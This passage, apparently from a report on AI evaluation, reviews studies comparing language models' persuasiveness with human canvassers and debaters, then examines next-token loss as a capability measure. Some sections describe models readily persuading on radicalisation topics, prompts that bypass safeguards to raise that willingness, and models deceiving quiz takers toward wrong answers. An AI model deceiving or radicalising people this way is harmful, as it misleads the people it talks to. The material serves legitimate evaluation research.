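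The study also seemed to show that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected a calculation error in that comparison in *Author Correction*. The corrected *P* value is 0.07 instead of 0.04, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

Much larger experiments suggest the benefit of personal data is small. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Giving the models information about the listener raised their persuasive effect by 0.43 points on average, and by less than one point in every version the researchers tried. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar result for written messages, in which GPT-4 texts tailored to as many as nine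 personal attributes did no better than a well-written general text.

The 2025 experiments compared conversation with a model against two controls, no persuasion and a fixed 200-word message from the same model. Conversation was about one and a half times as effective as the fixed message, moving people 2.9 points further with GPT-4o and 3.6 points further with GPT-4.5. No human persuaders took part, so even with 77,000 participants the experiments can't show whether any of the models is more or less persuasive than a person.

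The results show how much elicitation matters. Prompting models to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for simply telling them to be persuasive. The effects of two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

Human persuaders need an incentive to do their best too, so Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid them for success. In an experiment with 1,242 people, some took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Others tried to persuade them to choose a particular answer, which was correct on a random subset of the questions and wrong on the rest. Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time when it was a human.

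Because the direction was random, a persuader who said nothing would have "won" half the questions on average, however hard they were. The human persuaders scored about 10 points above this chance level, and Claude about 17.5.

Claude's lead was 3.5 points when it argued for the correct answer and 10.3 when it argued for the wrong one. That may be partly because people who took the quiz alone already got 70% right, which left less room to raise accuracy than to lower it. The lead also shrank by about a point with each question, from about 13 points on the first to roughly 4 by the tenth.

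Liu and colleagues suspect that people learned to distrust Claude. Quiz takers followed Claude 60.5% of the time after they had stayed at least 80% confident of a right answer while Claude argued for a wrong one, compared with 72.6% otherwise. There was no such drop for human persuaders. An experiment with one question per person would have missed this and reported about three times the lead that Claude still had over human persuaders at the end of the quiz.

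A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant advantage over people overall, though it was better at deception. This comparison is weaker because the human results came from the earlier experiment, so quiz takers were not randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a person.

### Canvassers and debating champions

The paid persuaders were still ordinary online workers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with much stronger human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In typed chats about ten British policy proposals, listeners talked to a human persuader or to one of several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, without being told which. A control group chatted with a model about a nonpolitical topic. Effects and leads in the table are in percentage points.

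| Human persuaders | Preparation and reward | Their effect | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | no preparation, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | a week's notice, £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | three hours of practice, prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | eight hours of paid research, choice of issues, prizes up to £1,000 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
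| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | eight more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The tournament had started with 1,154 online workers.

The models look nearly three times as persuasive as random online workers and about one and a half times as persuasive as the debaters, though the models were just as good in both comparisons. A researcher who tested only online workers would have overstated the models' lead over the best available people by almost a factor of two.

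The coached debaters' figure isn't quite comparable with the rest because it uses only the models' results from the coaching study. Measured the same way, the debaters had trailed by 6.0 points before coaching. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI, see how far each earlier conversation had shifted the listener, and read what the AI would have written in their place. After coaching, the debaters' own persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance.

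The effect of the choice of human opponents on the result is harder to see across separate studies, because the models changed too. Claude 3 Opus roughly matched amateur writers in 2024, and two years later newer models beat champions. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that results varied widely between studies and that differences in context explained much of the variation. The comparison within the 2026 study is cleaner because every group of people argued about the same ten issues in the same kind of chat.

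A group average could also hide one person who is more persuasive than the models. The highest individual estimate was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the models. But each debater had only about 18 conversations, so Hackenburg and colleagues used a method that pulls noisy individual results towards the group average, which would also make an outstanding person look more ordinary. Without that adjustment, three of 318 results were significantly above the models', but chance alone would have produced about 16 if everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the models. So there is no sign of a person more persuasive than the models, although 18 conversations would be too few to identify one reliably.

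Other kinds of expert might do better. Hackenburg and colleagues mention salespeople, negotiators and politicians, as well as people the listener already knows and trusts. The persuaders they tested were all strangers to the listener, and nobody could be heard or seen.

### Speed, length and facts

Speed and length gave the models a large advantage that has little to do with skill in argument. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the models' estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

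The unrestricted result is the relevant one for judging the risk of a chatbot that talks to voters, because a campaign has no reason to slow its chatbot down. Whether models argue better than champions is a question for the restricted result, which suggests that they don't. The experiment may also have slowed people down more than real work would, because the software blocked copying and pasting and didn't let persuaders type while they waited for a reply. A professional who runs a text campaign can paste in prepared answers.

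The extra words probably help because they contain more information. Unrestricted models made about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for restricted ones. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is a correlation among a few groups that also differed in other ways, but the 2025 experiments, in which researchers assigned the prompts at random, support the same explanation.

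Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and listeners' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, the prompt to use facts also lowered accuracy. Fact-checking rated 62% of the claims from one version of GPT-4o as accurate with this prompt, compared with 78% with other prompts. However, explicitly telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive, so falsehoods may be a by-product of producing so many claims. Either way, two models with the same persuasion score may differ greatly in how much they mislead people.

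### Real donations

People can change a rating without giving anything up, so Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether persuaders could get them to donate money. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Each listener received a £1 bonus and, after the conversation, could donate any part of it to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

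The researchers describe the model as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. The model's lead of 14.7 pence is fairly certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1. The ratio is less certain, because the control group had only 341 people and the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the lead is held at 14.7 pence, the model would be about 11 times as effective as the canvassers if their effect were 1.5 pence, and 2.3 times as effective if it were 11.6 pence.

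The experiment shows that the models' advantage extends beyond what people say on a survey. But giving away part of an unexpected pound is an easy decision, and a monthly donation or a vote may be much harder to influence.

### OpenAI's ChangeMyView percentile

OpenAI has reported persuasion as a percentile instead of a shift in opinion. ChangeMyView is a forum on the website Reddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. OpenAI collected human replies from the forum, had its models answer the same posts, and asked evaluators to rate the replies for persuasiveness on a five-point scale. If $M$ is the rating of a random reply from the model and $H$ the rating of a random human reply, the score is

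$$100 \times P(M > H).$$

Ars Technica's *Our models are more persuasive than 82% of Reddit users* gives scores of 38 for GPT-3.5, 77 for o1-mini and the high 80s for o1. According to *OpenAI Used Reddit to Test AI Persuasion Techniques*, OpenAI placed GPT-4o, o3-mini and o1 "within the top 80-90th percentile of humans". OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* says that the persuasion tests with human raters used a nearly finished version of o3-mini, and that OpenAI considered the results valid for the released version.

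A high percentile may require little skill. Suppose evaluators give half of the human replies a 1, 30% a 2, 15% a 3, 4% a 4 and 1% a 5. A model whose replies all get a 3 beats 80% of the human replies, ties with 15% and loses to 5%. That puts it at the 80th percentile, or the 87.5th if a tie counts as half a win. Yet its replies are all middling, and it would always lose to a debater whose replies all get a 4.

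The percentile also ranks the model against replies, not people, so OpenAI didn't measure whether it is more persuasive than "82% of Reddit users". If every member of the forum wrote the same mix of good and bad replies, a model that won 82% of comparisons would probably be more persuasive than any of them. If a tenth of the members were far better than everyone else, a model with the same score might be less persuasive than everyone in that tenth.

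Random forum members are most like the random online workers in the 2026 study, who moved listeners about half as much as the debaters did. A model can beat nearly everyone in such a group and still be noticeably less persuasive than the experts. The evaluators were also rating arguments addressed to somebody else, so a high rating doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

### Simulated listeners and the willingness to persuade

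Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and some would be unethical, such as trying to talk participants into violence. Developers sometimes use a second model as the listener instead. In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, one model tries to get another to donate money, and in MakeMeSay it tries to get the other to say a particular word.

These tests have no human reference point for either the persuader or the listener. If a model gets a donation in 70% of conversations, the listener may be gullible, and a different listener could halve the score without any change in the persuader. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, note that such tests assume models respond as people do, which many researchers dispute. In its 2024 study, Anthropic tried using models to judge how persuasive the arguments were, but their scores did not correlate well with people's. Anthropic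 suspected that models might favour their own writing or be too ready to agree with whatever they read.

Kowal and colleagues' Attempt to Persuade Eval uses simulated listeners to measure how often a model will try to persuade someone. It has 600 topics in six categories, from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and serious crimes. The simulated listener starts out disagreeing with a statement, the tested model is instructed to change the listener's mind, and another model judges whether each message tries to do so. The eval doesn't score the listener's final opinion, so the realism of the simulation matters much less.

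Many leading models often tried to persuade, even on topics such as radicalisation, where they would refuse a direct request for help. Prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards made some of them even more willing to try.

A high score on this test indicates weak safeguards, but the test doesn't measure how persuasive a model is. An unpersuasive model that argues for anything would score higher than a very persuasive one that refuses harmful requests. Someone who wants to use a model to recruit for a violent group needs one that is both willing and persuasive, so an evaluator has to measure both. The quiz experiment happened to provide some evidence of each, since Claude and DeepSeek argued for wrong answers when instructed to and often succeeded.

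### How long the effect lasts and who would listen

In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month. Effects on belief in conspiracy theories may fade more slowly. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced such belief by about 21%, and the effect was still present two months later.

Hackenburg and colleagues followed up after a longer interval in their 2026 study. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same proposals again. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The models' lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the model nor the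 canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

Most of the effect therefore disappears, though apparently not at a steady rate. If 60% of it faded every month, almost nothing would remain after ten months. This comparison is rough because the one-month and ten-month results come from different experiments. The immediate effect matters more for a conversation the day before an election, while the later effect is a better guide to lasting changes in public opinion. Over several months, repeated conversations might maintain the effect, or people might grow wary of the model, as the quiz takers seem to have done. These experiments didn't test which would happen.

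The researchers paid participants, at about £12 an hour in the 2026 study, and the typical chat on policy lasted 14 minutes, though participants could end it after two exchanges. Few people give a stranger's political message that much time. Suppose a campaign contacts 100,000 people and 1% of them stay for a full conversation. If the model shifts those 1,000 people by an average of 12.9 points, the average shift across everyone contacted is 0.13 points. With champion debaters instead, it would be 0.08 points. The campaign would gain more by getting 2% of people to stay than by replacing the debaters with the model.

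A campaign can't afford to hire enough champion debaters for 100,000 conversations, but it could run that many copies of a model. For most campaigns, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is a leaflet or no contact at all, so the models' effect compared with no persuasion may matter more than their lead over experts.

### Choosing whom to influence

Greenblatt objects that persuasion tests leave out much of the work of persuasion, which is choosing whom to influence and for what purpose. The objection applies to all of these experiments, because researchers assigned the listeners at random and gave the persuaders their goals. The only exception is that the debaters, though not the models, voted on which policy issues to argue about.

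The results suggest that these choices matter. In the 2026 study, the models' lead over people ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points depending on the issue. The lead was 8.7 points among listeners whose initial agreement was well below average and 3.7 among those who started well above average, partly because the second group had less room to move. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a model set up to be as persuasive as possible would shift people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. These differences are about as large as the gap between the models and the champion debaters.

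They probably understate the objection, because every point on the scale counts the same in an experiment. Outside the experiment, convincing one official who can approve a contract may matter far more than convincing 1,000 people who can't. The finding that personal data adds little doesn't address this, because it concerns how to phrase an argument for a given listener, not which listener to choose.

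Better persuasion can still decide the outcome once somebody has chosen well where to use it. For example, a campaign might be able to hold 10,000 conversations and need 400 more votes to win a district. Canvassers who gain three votes per 100 conversations would bring in 300, while a model that gains five would bring in 500, enough to win. In a district where the campaign needs 5,000 more votes, it would lose with either. The benefit of persuading well depends on choosing the right place to do it, so a model that is good at only one of these skills may achieve very little alone.

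The objection therefore matters most for a model that acts on its own, without people choosing its targets. An evaluator could test how well a model both chooses targets and persuades them by giving it and an experienced campaign manager the same goal, the same list of 1,000 people and a limit of 50 conversations, then comparing what each achieves.

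## Next-token loss on domain text as a steadier measure

Greenblatt's alternative to the vulnerability tests was next-token loss on text about computer security, which requires neither human participants nor an answer key. An evaluator collects suitable text, runs the model over it once, and records how much probability the model gave to each token that came next. The result is usually less noisy than a score on questions, but it is harder to interpret, because it is not obvious how a loss of 0.4 bits per byte compares with guessing, a perfect score or a specialist's performance.

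### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

A language model reads a text from left to right and at each point gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability it gave to the token $x_t$ after reading the earlier ones, its next-token loss over $T$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log_2 p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

The unit is bits per token, and a token costs one more bit each time its probability halves. Perplexity is $2^L$. To get bits per byte, we divide the total number of bits by the length of the text in bytes, $B$:

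$$\mathrm{BPB} = \frac{T \times L}{B}.$$

The phrase "patch the server", for example, has 16 bytes including the spaces. If a model divides it into three tokens, one for each word, and gives them probabilities of 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4, their losses are 3, 1 and 2 bits, an average of 2 bits per token. The perplexity is 4, meaning that the model was as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The total loss is 6 bits over 16 bytes, or 0.375 bits per byte.

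Suppose a second model's tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, splits "server" in two. If this model gives the whole phrase the same probability, its total loss is also six bits, but over four tokens. Its average loss is then 1.5 bits per token and its perplexity is 2.8. Both look better than the first model's scores, although the prediction is equally good. Bits per byte stays at 0.375, so researchers prefer it for comparing models with different tokenizers.

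An ideal compression program using the model's predictions would also need six bits to store the phrase. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) therefore reports loss as a percentage of the text's original size. On text from July 2026, the open model Gemma-4-31B could compress English fiction to 9.17% of its size and C++ code to 3.16%, or about 0.73 and 0.25 bits per byte. Code is more repetitive than fiction, so its lower figure doesn't mean that Gemma is better at programming than at writing fiction. Scores aren't comparable across languages either, because some scripts need three bytes for a character where English needs one, which lowers bits per byte without any better prediction (*Apples to Apples?*, 2026).

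Two losses are therefore comparable only if they are measured on the same text. Even then, we don't know the lowest possible loss. A perfect predictor would still have some loss, because writers make choices that nobody could foresee.

### Graded results and random error

Accuracy measures only whether the model's top choice is right. If a model raises the probability of the right answer from 30% to 45% while a wrong answer stays at 50%, it still gets no mark, though its loss on the right answer falls from 1.74 bits to 1.15. On a two-choice question, a rise from 49% to 51% earns a full mark, though the loss barely changes.

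By the formula used for the BoolQ baseline, a score of 60% on 500 questions has a standard error of 2.2 points. The matching calculation for loss has to allow for the fact that tokens in the same document aren't independent. A report on an unfamiliar program, for example, may be hard to predict throughout. With $D$ documents of $m$ tokens each, the standard error is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{Dm}}\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

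where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the loss from token to token and $\rho$ is the correlation between the losses of two tokens in the same document. Take 500 documents of 1,000 tokens, with $\sigma$ at 3 bits and $\rho$ at 0.02. If we treated the tokens as independent, we would get a standard error of 0.004 bits per token. The correct figure is 0.019, because the half million tokens carry only as much information as about 24,000 independent ones. In practice, an evaluator can skip $\rho$ by averaging the loss within each document and treating the 500 averages as the sample.

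Points and bits are different units, so we compare each standard error with the gap we want to detect. Suppose a second model scores 62% on the same questions, and on a fifth of them one model is right and the other wrong. Its lead of 2 points has a standard error of 2 points, so it could easily be luck. Suppose the second model's loss is also 0.05 bits per token lower, and this difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 bits from document to document. The standard error is then 0.009 bits, less than a fifth of the difference. These figures are invented, but they show how an improvement can be clear in loss even when the difference in accuracy could easily be luck.

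Loss isn't always the steadier measure, because a single token that the model considered nearly impossible can add 20 bits or more to the total. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) tested the small model GPT-Neo-1.3B on about 1,000 passages. The model guessed the next token correctly 54.7% of the time (±0.9 points), while its perplexity was 17.8 (±7.8). Perplexity is an exponential of the loss, so a few badly predicted passages can dominate it. An evaluator should therefore average the loss itself and use plenty of text. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) aimed for at least 100,000 tokens from each domain.

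### Scoring the text of correct answers

A model's score also fluctuates during training, so stopping a little earlier or later can change it. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that the accuracy of billion-parameter models on one science test varied by 1.7 points over the last 30 saved versions. They asked which benchmarks separate models clearly despite this noise. Their data cover 30 benchmarks and several hundred open models (375 according to the abstract, 465 according to the introduction) with 60 million to 32 billion parameters.

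They define a benchmark's signal as the largest difference between any two comparable models, and its noise as the standard deviation over the last few saved versions of one model. Both are divided by the average score:

$$\text{signal} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j - m_k|}{\bar{m}}, \qquad \text{noise} = \frac{s}{\bar{m}}.$$

To test whether the signal-to-noise ratio matters, they used models trained on 25 collections of text. For each pair of collections, they checked whether small models ranked the two in the same order as larger models did. The rankings tended to agree more often on benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio, with a correlation of 0.79.

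They then replaced each benchmark's usual score with the bits per byte of the correct answer. If the question is 12 times 12, the evaluator measures the probability the model gives to "144". With this change, small models predicted the ranking of larger ones more accurately on 90.0% of the benchmarks. It also reduced the error of scaling laws, which are curves fitted to small models to predict a larger one, on 73.3% of them. The table gives five examples, with the usual score first and bits per byte second.

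| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Pairs ranked correctly | Scaling-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 1.9 → 88.6 | 51.0% → 90.0% | 11.9% → 1.9% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 → 41.8 | 68.3% → 95.3% | 23.6% → 1.0% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 9.8 → 35.9 | 89.0% → 92.0% | 4.3% → 0.4% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 → 8.8 | 73.3% → 72.7% | 0.5% → 1.3% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 23.8 → 29.0 | 59.7% → 61.7% | 7.6% → 27.8% |

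The largest gains are on mathematics and programming, where small models solve so few problems that ranking them by accuracy is little better than chance. Bits per byte can show that a model is getting closer to the right answer before it solves any problems. This could help a developer notice a dangerous skill early, although it is less useful for a strong model that already solves many of the tasks.

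However, this measure scores the text of correct answers, which somebody has to write and check, so it differs from the one Greenblatt proposed. On DiverseVul, it would score the probability of each label, "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable", even when the label is wrong. Heineman and colleagues' formula also uses the same measure for both small and larger models. It showed that bits per byte in small models predicted bits per byte in larger ones, which isn't quite the same as predicting how many problems the larger ones would solve.

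### Whether loss on a subject tracks skill in it

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) came closer to Greenblatt's proposal. It measured the loss of 31 public models on about 100 million characters of recent text in each of three areas: web pages for general knowledge, GitHub code for programming, and research papers for mathematics. It then compared these losses with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks. In each area the correlation was about −0.95, where −1 would mean that scores rise in a perfect straight line as loss falls. Across all three areas it was −0.93, and a straight line predicted a model's average score with a typical error of 3.1 points.

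Loss was a much weaker predictor when the text didn't match the skill, as with GitHub code for general knowledge or web pages for mathematics. Even a slight mismatch had some effect. The correlation between loss and MMLU scores was −0.89 for web pages and −0.93 for textbooks. By analogy, loss on news stories about data breaches would probably be a poor measure of a model's skill at reverse engineering, and loss on detailed accounts of how people solved reverse-engineering problems would be a better one.

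Huang and colleagues left the three Qwen models out of the mathematics correlation because those models had apparently seen some of the benchmark problems in training. The Qwen models generally scored higher than their loss predicted, so loss may help expose inflated scores. But leaving out models that don't fit also raises the correlation, and the researchers based the exclusion on a statistical test for memorised text, not on the developer's records.

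In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the earlier programming comparison with more advanced code models but found no clear correlation between loss and benchmark score. They then tested the models on more programming languages and tasks, measured loss on GitHub projects created between May and November 2024, and gave every model brief extra training in how to format its answers. One small model returned 136 empty answers on a single benchmark before this training and one afterwards. With all these changes, the correlation between loss and the logarithm of the score was −0.956.

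So part of the problem was probably that the benchmark scores mixed programming skill with the ability to follow a format. But Xuyang and colleagues changed several things at once, so we can't tell which change restored the relationship. They also chose the logarithmic curve after comparing how well different curves fitted.

The shape of the curve matters most when predicting scores for models better than those already tested. Suppose scores are 30% at a loss of 0.5 bits per character and 40% at 0.4. A straight line predicts 50% at 0.3 and 70% at 0.1. If every fall of 0.1 instead multiplies the score by 4/3, as a logarithmic relationship implies, the predictions are 53% and 95%. The gap between the two curves therefore grows from 3 points to 25. Neither curve is capped at 100%, and the second would soon exceed it.

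More recently, Tan and colleagues measured the loss of 80 models on the July 2026 text and reported a strong association with MMLU accuracy. This is encouraging, but MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge, which is closer to general text than to breaking into computers. The categories in their benchmark closest to security are source code and computer science papers.

Much of the agreement between loss and skill may come from models being trained on similar text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when their loss is the same, even if their size and design differ. A developer can roughly meet this condition when comparing versions of its own model, but someone comparing a Chinese model with an American one usually can't, because neither developer's training data are public.

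Average loss can also hide how well a model predicts the part of a text that an evaluator cares about. Magnusson and colleagues found that a few very common strings account for most of the loss. Suppose a 500-token security report has 20 technical tokens with a loss of 6 bits each and 480 ordinary tokens with a loss of 2 bits each. One new model lowers the loss on the ordinary tokens by 5%, or 48 bits in total. Another lowers the loss on the technical tokens by a third, or 40 bits in total. The first model has the lower average loss, though the second has learned far more about security.

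*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) gives an example from financial models compressed to make them cheaper to run. Perplexity on Wikipedia text ranked the compression methods correctly for classification tasks but not for questions involving numbers. One method had better perplexity than another but did worse on all the numerical tasks. Perplexity on financial text might have ranked the methods better, but any single average could hide a loss of arithmetic ability if the model still predicted everything else well.

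### People are worse at this than small models

We could try to give loss a meaning by measuring how well people predict text. Shlegeris and colleagues had 60 people read random web pages one token at a time and guess what came next. They were right on 29% of their 18,530 guesses. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, was right 56% of the time. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth as many parameters, was more accurate than every participant.

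Practice didn't seem to help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and were still right only 26–32% of the time. The token format may have put people at a disadvantage, because models divide some words in unfamiliar places. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, but this filter also removed many rare names that models predict better than people do.

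A single guess gives an accuracy, not a loss, and nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens. In a second experiment, Shlegeris and colleagues showed 54 people the true next token alongside another candidate and asked how likely each was to be correct. Let $h(y)$ be a person's probability for the true token $y$, and $r(x,y)$ the ratio $h(x)/h(y)$ for any candidate $x$. Because the probabilities of all tokens add up to one,

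$$h(y) = \frac{1}{\sum_x r(x,y)}.$$

If there were only three tokens, and a person considered one wrong token twice as likely as the true one and the other wrong token just as likely as the true one, the ratios would add up to 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. The person's probability for the true token would then be 1/4, which is a loss of 2 bits. For a real vocabulary, the researchers estimated the sum from about ten candidate tokens per prompt, which they drew from the small model GPT-2.

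People again did worse than the small models. The exact human perplexity isn't reliable, because the experiment covered only 120 prompts and some players found the scoring hard to understand. People may also know roughly what comes next but be bad at giving probabilities for it. Shlegeris and colleagues reject an earlier estimate that put human perplexity at 12, better than GPT-3's 20.5. That estimate came from extending a curve far beyond the weak models it was fitted to.

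By this measure, language models were superhuman at next-token prediction while they still wrote less coherently than people. A writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to estimate the probability of every plausible one, taking into account even the author's habits of spelling and punctuation. Human performance can't serve as a warning level, since models passed it long before they could do anything dangerous. Security specialists would presumably predict security text better than these volunteers predicted web pages, but their loss would still reflect a skill they never use at work.

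### Tokenizers and the arrangement of probabilities

Bits per byte corrects for the number of tokens but doesn't remove every effect of the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, show this with untrained models that give all $V$ tokens in their vocabulary the same probability. Their loss is $\log_2 V$ bits per token, so

$$\mathrm{BPB} = \frac{T}{B}\log_2 V.$$

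A larger vocabulary raises the loss per token but splits text into fewer tokens, and the two effects don't cancel. On English web text, bits per byte is lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000. Untrained models using two published tokenizers, each with 200,000 tokens, differ by 0.88 bits per byte. The difference could be much smaller after training, so Schaeffer and Koyejo also examined trained models.

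They took models that other researchers had trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenizers, and compared bits per byte with scores on four benchmarks. The correlations ranged from +0.02 on a grammar test to −0.30 on a mathematics test, whereas Huang and colleagues found about −0.95. These results also count against the claim in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the link between loss and ability holds when the tokenizer changes but the training data stay fixed.

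These models all had between 1.0 and 1.6 billion parameters and were much more alike than Huang and colleagues' 31, and correlations are usually weaker among similar models. Their scores were also noisy, varying only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much between tokenizers as between training runs. If the variation between tokenizers includes this noise, even a perfect measure of ability could have a correlation of only about 0.55 to 0.91 with the scores. But noise can't fully explain the weak correlations, because the grammar test had the least noisy scores and the weakest correlation. Loss seems good at distinguishing very different models but poor at distinguishing similar ones with different tokenizers.

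Schaeffer and Koyejo offer an explanation of how loss on multiple-choice questions can fall while accuracy stays the same. The probability of the correct answer's text is the product of three probabilities: that the model gives one of the listed options, that it picks the right one, and that it words it exactly as expected. If these are 1/8, 1/2 and 1, the loss on the answer is 3 + 1 + 0 = 4 bits. If another model gives a listed option half the time but is no better at picking the right one, its loss is only 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 bits. Its accuracy will be the same, because the scoring compares only the listed options. In 49 trained models, changing the tokenizer mostly affected the first of the three probabilities.

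Two models that share a tokenizer can have the same loss but different accuracy, because loss depends only on the probability of the correct token. In an example from *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026), two models each give the correct token a probability of 0.4 at every step of a short sentence. One gives every other token a lower probability, so its first choice is always right. The other gives a wrong token a probability of 0.5, so its first choice is always wrong. Both have 0.463 bits per byte. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one. If a model becomes more confident without a large enough gain in accuracy, its perplexity gets worse even if it makes fewer mistakes.

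### What a single pass over a text leaves out

Before releasing a model that has learned to predict text, companies usually train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and use tools. Huang and colleagues tested only models without this further training, because it adapts a model to conversations with a user and changes how it predicts other text. The model's loss on security articles may then rise even as it becomes much better at security work. A developer could instead report the loss from before the further training, but that figure would leave out even a large gain from practising on hacking tasks.

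Loss also doesn't reflect a model's reasoning before it answers or the software it can use. GPT-5's rank among the professionals on the university network depended heavily on which agent ran it, but its loss on a fixed text would have been the same with every agent. Greenblatt's proposal therefore doesn't measure how well models do when they reason and use tools, which is what he most wanted to know.

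Document length can change which model looks better. Tan and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B-Base with RWKV7-G1J-7.2B, a model that keeps a compact running memory of the text instead of looking back at all of it. In compression, RWKV7 led by 0.07 percentage points near the start of scientific papers but trailed by 0.37 points between 16 and 32 kilobytes in. An evaluator who used only short security notes might therefore choose the wrong model for work on a large program.

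A model can also predict a passage well because it memorised it in training. Magnusson and colleagues removed training documents that shared a paragraph with their test text, but not for code, where short lines recur so often that matches mean little. Security text would be especially hard to filter, since many sites copy the same warnings and programmers reuse code. Tan and colleagues avoid much of the problem by collecting new text for each evaluation, though they accept that a recent date doesn't guarantee unseen content. A new security warning, for example, may quote one from last year.

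The method works even less well for persuasion, because a forum such as ChangeMyView contains many weak arguments and a model lowers its loss by predicting those too. A model that predicted the typical reply perfectly could still be no more persuasive than a typical member. An evaluator could check whether the model gives higher probabilities to replies that changed the reader's mind than to those that didn't, but this would at most show that the model recognises a good argument.

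Magnusson and colleagues, who measured loss on 546 domains including 100 Reddit forums and 100 programming languages, warn that lower loss in a domain doesn't necessarily mean more of the skill that people in it value. In one extreme example, the same model had a perplexity of 14 on one collection of academic papers and 391,171 on another that partly overlapped with it. They point out that such a difference can come from how someone prepared the files, in which case it isn't evidence of how well the model grasps science.

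### Fitting loss to a test with a human baseline

Loss could borrow a meaning from a test that people have taken. An evaluator would measure many models' loss on security text, give the same models a security test with a good human baseline, and fit a curve from loss to score. The curve would then show which loss corresponds to the human result. A common choice is an S-shaped curve,

$$A(L) = g + \frac{c - g}{1 + e^{k(L - L_0)}},$$

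where $A$ is accuracy, $g$ is the chance level, $c$ is the ceiling, $L_0$ is the loss at the midpoint and $k$ sets how steep the curve is. If people score $A_h$, the matching loss is

$$L_h = L_0 + \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{c - A_h}{A_h - g}.$$

In an invented example, the test is a balanced set of vulnerable and secure functions, so chance level is 50%, and errors in the answer key put the ceiling at 90%. The fitted curve has its midpoint at 0.40 bits per byte and a $k$ of 50. Professional reviewers average 80%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.378 on the curve. A new model has a loss of 0.36, which is below that, so the evaluator could predict without running the test that the model would beat the reviewers.

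However, the human result is uncertain. With ten reviewers and 100 functions, the 95% confidence interval for their average would run from about 72% to 88%. Those scores correspond to losses of 0.396 and 0.341, so the new model, with a loss of 0.36, might not have reached human level. Knowing its exact loss doesn't help much when the human level is this uncertain. The range extends further toward lower losses because, near the maximum score, a large improvement in loss raises the score only slightly.

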